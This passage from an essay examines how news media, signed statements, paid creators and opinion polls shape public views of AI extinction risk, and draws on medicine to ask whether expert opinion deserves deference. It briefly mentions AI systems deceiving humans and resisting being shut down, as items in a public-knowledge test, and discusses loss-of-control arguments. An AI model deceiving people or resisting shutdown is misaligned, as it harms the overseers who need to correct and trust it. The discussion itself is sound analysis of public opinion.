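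These studies count speakers in all AI news, including people who may have said nothing about AI risk, such as someone quoted about a new shopping chatbot. The mix of speakers in stories about extinction could be very different.

### Which dangers make the news

News articles about AI mention existential risk much less often than societal or legal risks. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify the negative effects each article described and sort them into categories. Of the 16,312 articles that described any negative effects, 50.6% mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination. Existential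 risk came fifth of six categories at 7.24%, ahead of only environmental risk at 1.86%.

The share is smaller still when measured against everything written about AI. The whole sample held 42,853 articles, many of which described no harm at all, so

0.0724 × 16,312 ≈ 1,181 articles, and 1,181 ÷ 42,853 ≈ 2.8%.

By this estimate roughly one AI article in 36 touched on existential risk, in a period that includes the open letters of 2023.

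The sample has serious gaps. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they identified, largely because of paywalls, so the papers that specialists read are probably under-represented. They also dropped six of their twelve categories because GPT-4o sorted them too unreliably, so the category ranked fifth of six might have ranked differently among all twelve. A count of articles also doesn't show how many people read each one, and a single front-page warning can reach more readers than a hundred items about privacy.

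Coverage differed modestly by outlets' political leaning. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on AI's harms, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. Left-leaning outlets mentioned environmental risk more often, in 2.4% of such articles compared with 0.7% for right-leaning outlets.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares coverage in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, sorting 12,385 articles into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue compiled from 56 existing classifications of risk. The repository has no separate domain for existential risk, which falls mostly under the safety and failures of AI systems. About 20% of the American articles mentioned a risk in that domain.

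Left-leaning American outlets wrote about unreliable systems, such as chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about dangerous capabilities, including the loss of control over civilisation and extinction. Discrimination appeared in 36.1% of articles from the right and 24.9% from the left, but the right often worried about systems biased against conservatives, and the left about facial recognition and mortgage software that harm people of colour. Two readers who tell a pollster they worry about biased AI could therefore mean nearly opposite things.

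News and research also rank the risks differently. Misinformation came last of the seven domains in the documents behind the repository, though 46% of them mentioned it, and it was more prominent in the news. Deliberate misuse ranked third in the documents and second in the news. Only the rankings can be compared, because a paper that tries to list every risk will mention more of them than a news story about one fraud. Journalists seem to prefer harms with identifiable victims, while research gives more room to failures in the systems themselves. People who took their priorities from the news would rank job losses well above loss of control.

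### The charge of hype

Critics of AI journalism more often call it too enthusiastic than too alarmist. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes the coverage as industry-led and generally positive. In Straight Arrow News's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Felix Simon, who studies AI and the news, says reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny.

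João Magalhães and Rik Smit think the charge that the press hypes AI is too simple. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they studied *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, and found reporting that was more critical and uncertain than that charge suggests. All three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and presented its arrival as inevitable but its course as open. But Magalhães thinks that treating AI as unavoidable serves the large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more room to people who want to resist it altogether.

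Coverage has become less positive since then. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026) reports that 41% of the 3,481 articles in CARMA's next analysis, covering July to September 2026, framed AI as a risk or harm, up from 28% in 2025. In September, the month Jacob Coxon resigned, fear and concern exceeded excitement for the first time, making up 38% of the emotional signals CARMA recorded, compared with 32% for excitement. Positive articles fell from 47% in the first half of the year to 32%, but balanced articles rose from 12% to 32%, so the share that was neither positive nor balanced fell from 41% to 36%.

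### Two statements, two kinds of authority

Most people who know that scientists worry AI could cause human extinction probably learned it from a signed public statement. The best-known is the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. More than 350 people had signed it by then, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, more than a hundred professors of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

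The one-sentence statement appealed to the expertise of its signatories. Its website let visitors filter the names into "AI scientists" and "other notable figures", a group that included Bill Gates and the congressman Ted Lieu. The statement left out causes, probabilities and remedies, which helped people who disagreed about all three to sign it. The signatures showed convincingly that the worry was respectable within the field, but not how common it was, because nobody knows how many researchers read the statement and declined to sign.

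The executives' names could make the warning more or less credible. People seldom say their own product might kill everyone, so the admission seems to go against the executives' interest. Critics replied that the warning advertises how powerful the product is, and that it encourages regulation that large companies can afford but small competitors can't.

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter of March 2023, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, but news reports led with other names: Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the musician will.i.am, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Steve Bannon, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Paolo Benanti, a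 Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. No head of a leading AI company signed. The statement had more than 800 signatories at launch and over 100,000 by the end of the year.

This looks like a step down by the standard of Yampolskiy's cancer comparison, because Prince Harry's signature is no evidence about whether a superintelligent system would escape control. But the organisers also claimed that people who agree on almost nothing else object to having superintelligence built without their consent, and the signatures of a duke, a friar and a right-wing broadcaster are relevant evidence for that. The signatories were hand-picked, though, and a good poll would be better evidence of what the public wants. The text separates the two kinds of authority, leaving scientists to judge whether superintelligence is safe and the public to decide whether to go ahead.

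### Paid voices

Counts of newspaper sources leave out creators on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, from whom many younger adults get their news. Some of these creators take money from organisations with a position on AI risk.

Among groups worried about AI, the Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator funds creators who make material about the dangers of AI. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, sponsored a 2025 episode of the popular science channel SciShow entitled *We've Lost Control of AI*. On the other side, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI. *Wired* has reported that Build American AI, a non-profit linked to the fund, paid influencers to promote American AI and present Chinese AI as a threat. Technology companies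 also pay creators to recommend their products.

A sponsored creator may believe what they say, and SciShow named its sponsor. But when nobody discloses the payment, viewers mistake a campaign message for the independent judgment of someone they trust. American disclosure rules deal mainly with product endorsements, so a paid opinion about AI policy can more easily go unlabelled. Nobody has published a reliable count of paid content about AI on these platforms, so it is impossible to say which side gains more.

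### False balance

When journalists can't judge a dispute, they traditionally quote one person from each side. This produces false balance when the evidence or expert opinion is lopsided.

Climate change is the standard example of how balanced reporting can misrepresent expert opinion. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, examined 636 articles about global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were warming the planet and the view that natural variation explained the warming. Another 35% reported both views but stressed the human contribution. By the end of that period, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for the world's governments, had concluded that humans were responsible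 for most of the recent warming. Maxwell Boykoff later repeated the analysis and found that American newspaper coverage in 2005 and 2006 no longer departed significantly from the scientific consensus.

Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, tested what such pairing does to readers. In an experiment published in 2016, he showed people how a panel of leading economists had divided on various policy questions. The economists nearly all agreed on some questions and were split on others. One group of readers saw only the numbers. Another also saw a comment from an economist on each side. The second group found it harder to tell the questions with a consensus from those without one, even though they had the same numbers.

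Koehler's result suggests that the obvious remedy, adding a line saying that most experts agree, would not work well. Two well-argued quotations seem to leave a stronger impression on readers than a percentage.

In 2005, Sharon Dunwoody, who taught journalism at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a more thorough remedy called weight-of-evidence reporting. Reporters find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies, and give each view space in proportion to its support. They don't have to decide who is right, which they are rarely able to do. They can still include dissenters, but should make clear that those people disagree with most experts.

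### When the experts themselves disagree

The Boykoffs could identify false balance in climate coverage because they could compare it with the climate panel's assessment. There is no such benchmark for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Researchers are divided on it, so presenting LeCun's estimate beside Yampolskiy's isn't false balance in the climate sense, but it still misleads by showing only the two extremes. Most researchers who have answered surveys fall between them, and a viewer who has watched two people argue with certainty may never learn that researchers are usually uncertain.

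Weight-of-evidence reporting can cover expert disagreement accurately, if less dramatically than a debate, when the reporter describes the range of opinion instead of deciding which side is right. For example, the first *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired and governments received in January 2025, stated that some experts find loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

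The method also depends on asking experts the right question. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Eighty replied. A quarter said never, and about two thirds said it was more than 25 years away. *MIT Technology Review* published his article as *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had asked about timing, not danger. Someone can expect superintelligence in thirty years and be frightened of it now. A reporter who relied on the headline would have attributed to the experts an opinion they had not been asked for.

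In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, tried to apply lessons from climate change to misinformation about superintelligence. Psychological research suggests that false beliefs are hard to dislodge, so Baum considered prevention the most promising approach. He suggested educating prominent people before they take a public position, damaging the reputations of those who spread misinformation, opposing institutions that spread it, steering the media towards constructive debates, and possibly using the law. To counter misinformation already circulating, he recommended building and publicising a consensus among experts, addressing people's motives for believing false claims, warning audiences in advance, and explaining exactly what is wrong with a claim.

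Educating commentators about what each side claims and correcting survey headlines would improve the debate whoever turns out to be right, and neither requires a consensus. For example, the argument about loss of control rests on instrumental convergence and doesn't require a conscious or malicious machine, though many people think it does. A sceptic can acknowledge this and still reject the argument.

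Penalties are harder to justify, because calling a statement misinformation implies that somebody knows it to be false, and no one can yet know that about "superintelligence will never be built" or "AI will probably kill us all". If critics could damage the reputation of everyone who made such a forecast, they would mostly punish whichever side had less support in the media. People on the other side of the argument from Baum, whose institute exists to study catastrophes, would name different offenders.

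His proposal to build expert consensus has a subtler problem. Climate scientists' agreement impresses outsiders because it grew out of decades of measurements that could have contradicted it. Agreement among AI researchers is weaker evidence about the danger if organisers bring them together to produce it and persuade the public. Meetings can still help when they get researchers to state what observations would change their minds. But the 2025 statement makes broad scientific consensus a condition for lifting its proposed ban, which gives both camps a reason to fight over whose opinion counts as scientific.

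## What do polls show the public believes, and how firmly?

The longest useful record of how Americans feel about AI comes from Pew Research Center (2026), a polling organisation. Since 2021 it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table gives the share who were more concerned than excited, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

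| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Concern rose by 15 percentage points, and 14 of those points came between December 2022 and August 2023. ChatGPT was released about two weeks before that period began, and the pause letter and the statement on extinction both appeared during it. The timing fits the premise that media attention gives people opinions. But millions of people also tried a chatbot for the first time in those months, and the poll can't separate the effect of using one from the effect of reading about AI.

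Most of the change came from the middle answer. The share who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36% in those months, while the share who were more excited fell from 15% to 10%, according to the full results from Pew Research Center. Pew reworded the question after 2021, so that year's figure is hard to compare with the rest, but the wording was the same before and after the jump.

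The national level of concern about AI has hardly changed since 2023, though Pew Research Center found that concern kept rising among adults under 30, reaching 55% in June 2026. Gallup (2026), which asked different questions, found that Americans' attitudes towards AI improved for two years before worsening in 2026.

### The parties change places

The national average has stayed flat since 2023 because concern fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties barely changed.

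Pew's question is about daily life, but opinion on existential risk has also split along political lines. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told the polling company YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The split was visible before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. In early 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned about any technology ending the human race.

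Much of the change in opinion since 2023 probably reflects party loyalty, because liberals and conservatives moved in different directions in response to the same technology. John Zaller's account of public opinion predicts a pattern like this. People who follow politics closely know where their party stands and accept the messages that suit it, so the most committed partisans should move first and furthest once politicians take sides. Democrats may also be reacting to the friendliness between AI companies and the Trump administration.

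### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, 34% of people in the median country were more concerned than excited about it, and in South Korea only 16% were. Americans and South Koreans could both be right, since AI may do more good in daily life in one country than in the other.

Dreksler, Law and colleagues reviewed the research for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Their review, *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), reports that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. They warn that most surveys come from North America and Europe and that the Global South is badly under-represented. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed the September warnings, suggests that British opinion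 has recently moved in the same direction as American opinion.

### Four polls in one month

Between 13 September and 13 October 2026, while AI risk was still in the headlines, at least four pollsters asked Americans how dangerous AI was. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a poll that the London firm Public First ran for Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) report their own polls. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* carries ABC News's account of its poll with *The Washington Post* and Ipsos.

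| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great a risk AI poses of destroying humanity | 63% at least a "moderate risk" |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | A majority worried |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September, national poll of adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
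| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |

A newspaper could truthfully report that three quarters of Americans fear for human survival, or that only a third see a high risk of extinction. Opinion can't have moved by 40 points in the few weeks between polls, so most of the gap must come from differences in the questions.

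The largest part of it seems to come from where each headline cuts the scale. Quinnipiac's 73% combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were somewhat concerned. Politico's 63% consists of 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Counting only the stronger answers gives

- Quinnipiac, "very concerned": 38%
- Politico, "significant risk" or "almost certain": 20% + 17% = 37%
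- ABC, "high risk": 33%

The three polls now differ by five points instead of forty. This agreement is partly luck, because being very concerned about something is different from thinking it likely. Still, about a third of Americans gave a strongly worried answer to every version of the question, and roughly another third chose a milder worried answer when the pollster offered one.

Concern is also an ambiguous measure. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may reasonably be very concerned, given the stakes, while someone who puts it at 30% may be resigned to it. Quinnipiac's question is even easier to agree with, since "could potentially threaten" describes almost any danger that isn't impossible. The ABC question is harder to agree with. People also answered questions about hacking, which 73% called a high risk, and job losses, which 65% did, and extinction ranked last.

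CBS instead asked about AI systems that act on their own to harm people. That includes harms short of extinction, so someone who gave a worried answer could have been thinking of a chatbot that encourages suicide. Quinnipiac tried to separate misuse from autonomous AI by asking which was the greater concern, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The public therefore fears misuse more, although the arguments between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are mostly about loss of control.

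The size of the party gap depends on the question too. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* found little difference between Republicans and Democrats in the Politico poll, and The Blaze stressed that 17% on each side thought destruction almost certain. When those who saw a significant risk are included, the totals rise to 34% on the right and 43% on the left. The gap was wider in the ABC poll, where 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk. It was wider still on a different question in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 29% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious.

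### When wording matters and when it doesn't

Comparing polls by different companies can't isolate the effect of wording, because their samples differ too. Ipsos recruits its panel at random, for example, while YouGov's members sign themselves up. A better test is for one company to vary its own question, as YouGov did in April 2023.

In YouGov's first poll, of 20,810 adults, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Critics objected that earlier questions had mentioned "profound risks" and machines more intelligent than people, which might have primed the answers. YouGov then polled 1,000 people without those prompts, let them say that such an end was impossible, and listed AI beside eight other threats. Again, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI.

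YouGov also tested whether arguments changed people's views on a six-month pause in some AI development. It randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the question. The first gave no arguments, the second cited the technology leaders who wanted a pause, and the third added their critics' reply. Support was 57%, 61% and 60% respectively, and differences this small could be due to chance.

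Naming a cause of extinction made far more difference. Early in the second poll, 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but later 66% said they were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end humanity is worried that humanity will end. A specific cause apparently gives people something to picture, so they report more worry.

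The same poll covered nine threats to humanity, which gives a baseline for reading headlines about AI and extinction. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and a tenth were concerned about all nine threats, so some of the people who express concern about AI would evidently express it about anything on the list.

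### Opinions made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic account of such answers in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers had asked the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Only about 13 in 20 took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

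A simple model shows how few settled views this implies. Suppose a share *s* of people hold a fixed view and everyone else picks a side at random each time. The first group always gives the same answer, and half of the second group repeats its answer by luck, so

s + (1 − s)/2 = 13/20, which gives s = 0.3.

On that model, seven people in ten had a non-attitude. Their answers in 1960 matched those of 1956 and 1958 about equally well, as random answers would. If they had instead been changing their minds as events unfolded, their 1960 answers should have matched those of 1958 better.

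Critics have disputed how far this goes. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions get unstable answers even from people with real views, so some of the randomness comes from the questionnaire. Zaller's view that people hold loose collections of considerations falls somewhere between the two positions. But people will answer questions they have never thought about. When George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati residents in the late 1970s about the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which did not exist, about a third offered an opinion.

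### How AI does on the tests

The easiest way to detect non-attitudes is to let people say they don't know. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, so almost nobody was without a view. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, half gave no view and only 11% gave a positive one. The questions were not identical, but a difference that large suggests many ABC respondents chose a side because they had to. Those respondents seem to have leaned towards "good", so a forced choice can make the public look more favourable to AI as well as more decided.

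A middle option can hide the same uncertainty. Pew's question about concern and excitement has no "not sure" option, and only 1% of people skip it. But the 37% who feel "equally concerned and excited" could include people with no view as well as people with carefully balanced ones. When Pew asks whether AI will reduce the number of jobs and does offer "not sure", 14% choose it.

Converse's own test requires interviewing the same people again. Few surveys about AI do this, and Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the field's main gaps. Our World in Data also notes that most surveys of attitudes to AI measure them at only one point in time. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center did at least ask the same core questions in two rounds, each of about 1,300 adults, in February and March and in June and July.

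Stable national totals don't show that individuals hold firm opinions. If everyone in the country answered Pew's question by rolling a die, the national result would be about the same every year. But liberals and conservatives have moved in opposite directions, which is evidence against pure guessing because random answers wouldn't vary with ideology. Many people must be basing their answers on something, even if only a sense of which political side they are on.

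Opinion on extinction has been less stable than general concern about AI. YouGov's figure fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, and YouGov (2025) found it rising again after March 2025. Pew's measure of concern moved by no more than two points over those years. Worry about extinction was high in 2023, when the subject was in the news, and lower after coverage moved on, as one would expect if people answer from what they have heard recently.

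Open-ended questions don't suggest answers to people. When Pew asked Americans who were concerned about AI in 2021 to give their main reason in their own words, about a fifth mentioned the loss of jobs, and fewer than a tenth said that AI would become too powerful or outsmart people. So some people raised something like loss of control unprompted, but they were a small minority, at least before ChatGPT. More recently, YouGov had an AI interview people about the technology, and 32% brought up the responsibility and motives of the companies that make it.

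The same person can have both kinds of worry. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told reporters in October 2026 that his first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also quotes him on *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody". He added that he didn't know where AI would end up and could do nothing to control it. Yampolskiy complained of people who think the film qualifies them to join the debate, but Theusch doesn't claim that it qualifies him.

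People evidently overrate their understanding of AI, as they do with many subjects. In a CBS News poll (2025), 67% of Americans said they had a good understanding of what AI is. But when the Future of Life Institute (2025) tested people's knowledge of what AI can do, just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive humans, and even fewer correctly judged its ability to resist being shut down.

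Ignorance does not explain the worry, however. In YouGov's late 2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end humanity, compared with 36% of everyone. In 2023 the figure was 63% among people who used AI tools often and 37% among those who never did. The Future of Life Institute also found that people who scored high on its test were more likely to see the risks of advanced AI as a good reason not to build it, but the test may partly produce that result. If the correct answer is that AI can deceive people and resist being switched off, high scorers will tend to be people who already believe two premises of the argument for existential risk. The institute also has a stake in the finding because it campaigns against superintelligence.

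A firmly held belief should affect what else a person cares about. The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The voters who called extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two made up 25% of the whole sample, and more than nine in ten of those who called extinction likely.

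Some of them may expect extinction to be far off, or feel as helpless as Theusch does. But most probably don't hold the view the way Yampolskiy does. They find the idea plausible enough to agree with when a pollster raises it, but otherwise they don't act on it or think about it much.

People are firmer about what they want done. The October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. People can hold such preferences without estimating the probability of extinction, and majorities favoured caution under every wording that YouGov tried in 2023.

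### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares an audience's opinions before and after an hour-long event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works to prevent an AI catastrophe, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35 minutes, and took questions from the audience.

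About 180 people attended the event, and 89 completed the survey both before and after it. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

A few people crossing a boundary between ranges could account for the 20-point rise in the median, because the ranges in the middle of the scale are 20 points wide. The mean, with each answer placed at the middle of its range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 33% gave a higher one and 7% a lower one.

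Those who moved were mainly newcomers:

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row is based on two people who lowered their estimates, so it is almost no evidence about experts. The rest of the table looks like what Zaller would predict for people who have few considerations to weigh against a new message. Sensible people would also respond this way, because someone who already knows an argument has no reason to change their mind on hearing it again. We can't tell from the table whether the newcomers were learning or merely suggestible.

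The change in participants' confidence is more worrying. It rose by 0.3 on a five-point scale on average, but by 0.8 among those who had heard only a little about the subject before. The least informed people gained the most certainty after an hour with one speaker, even with a moderator raising objections, on a question that still deeply divides AI researchers.

The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have raised their estimates because they could tell what the event was meant to achieve. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, although the survey was anonymous and the paper describes most of these weaknesses.

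The greatest limitation of these numbers is that people who spend an evening on a book with that title are not typical of the public, or even of Harvard. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction, compared with 70% in a national poll in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024.

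## Why does lay opinion count for less in medicine, and does the reason carry over?

Yampolskiy's comparison with cancer assumes that whatever makes an oncologist's opinion better than a lawyer's has some counterpart in AI risk. An American doctor spends four years at medical school, then usually three to seven more treating patients under supervision, and can't practise without a state licence. Such long training deserves respect only if what it teaches is true, since people can also train for years in astrology. Doctors have unusually good ways of finding out when what they are taught is false.

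In breast screening, for example, American rules require a doctor who reads mammograms to have read at least 960 in the previous two years, and require the clinic to check whether women with suspicious scans turned out to have cancer. The doctor therefore sees many similar cases and learns the results fairly soon. Researchers test treatments in controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, so a large difference between the groups is unlikely to have any cause other than the treatment. Patients can also sue doctors over mistakes, and licensing boards can stop doctors from practising.

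### When experience becomes skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying skilled people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when experience produces real skill, but in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they concluded that a professional's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable clues about what will happen, and the professional must have had the chance to learn those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

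Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found that they were responding to real signs, and that a few of these were the opposite of the signs in adults.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Confidence doesn't guarantee accuracy either. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, but the training school's records showed that his assessments were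 almost worthless.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already argued that researchers paid too little attention to the task. In his theory, knowledge, temperament, mental skills and good strategies all matter, but they can't make up for a task that doesn't suit expertise. Experts tend to do well when what they judge doesn't change, the problem recurs and feedback is available. They do badly with unique problems and with predictions of human behaviour. His review found skill among livestock judges, astronomers and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say the consensus since the 1990s has been that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

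Physicians and nurses appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. The case for ignoring the lawyer is therefore strong for reading a scan but weaker for predicting how a patient will behave in five years, which a doctor may do little better than anyone else.

### Why medicine ranks expert opinion low

Doctors give little weight to one another's unsupported opinions. Evidence-based medicine, a movement named in the early 1990s, ranks kinds of evidence by how well they protect against error. In 2009 the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine issued a ranking with reviews of randomised trials at the top. The lowest level is expert opinion that nobody has critically appraised, or that rests on laboratory research or "first principles". Most arguments about AI takeover, including the one from instrumental convergence, would belong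 at that level.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why the ranking is so harsh. Heart-attack survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many cardiologists gave them drugs that made the heartbeat regular. This was plausible, and doctors could see the improvement on a monitor. But when the trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. A cardiologist could hardly have noticed the harm from experience, since some of these patients would have died anyway.

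Simple formulas often match or beat doctors' judgment too. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals with statistical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and less accurate in only 8.

People who defer to medicine rely on both doctors and a system that catches doctors' mistakes. Anyone who proposes the same deference to experts on AI risk needs to show that a similar system exists in that field, which is harder than showing that some people have studied the subject for a long time.

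### What patients know

Medicine gives lay people a say, too. In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in Scotland. Women in her position had a 9–10% chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk, because serious harm to the baby was unlikely and she thought most women would ask for a caesarean if told. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left severely disabled. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled in Montgomery's favour. The obstetrician knew the odds far better than Montgomery did, but it was Montgomery's decision whether to run the risk, and she needed to know the odds to make it.

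Patients also help to decide what researchers measure. In 2002, an international group that sets standards for arthritis trials invited patients to its conference. The patients told the researchers that fatigue, which trials rarely recorded, was among their worst symptoms, and the group later recommended measuring it. In England, each committee that writes guidelines for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence includes at least two lay members.

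AIDS activists went further and changed how researchers ran trials, as the sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996). In the late 1980s many researchers wanted tidy trials, in which participants took no other medicines and some received a placebo. Activists, many of them from the group ACT UP, said that it was wrong to ask dying people to accept these conditions, and that the conditions also produced bad data. Desperate patients lied to get into trials, took other drugs in secret, had chemists test their pills, and shared the pills with people who might be on the placebo. Looser rules that participants would actually follow could give more reliable results.

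Some of the government's statisticians agreed, and by the early 1990s activists had seats on the committees that planned the trials. The activists weren't always right. Many had pressed regulators to approve drugs that raised the number of immune cells, without waiting to see whether patients lived longer. In 1993 a large British, Irish and French trial found that early treatment with the drug AZT raised immune cell counts but did not prolong life. Some activists then began to call for larger and longer trials.

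The leading activists had taught themselves virology and trial design before most scientists would listen to them, so this was not a clear victory for lay opinion. Mark Harrington, one of the best known, was a scriptwriter who began by compiling a glossary of the words he didn't understand. By the time he was advising researchers, he was no longer a layman in any useful sense. But the activists knew some things, such as how trial participants really behaved, from being patients or living among them. Epstein's history is a reason to give weight to knowledge of the question, and not to treat credentials as the only sign of it.

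### Vaccines and COVID-19

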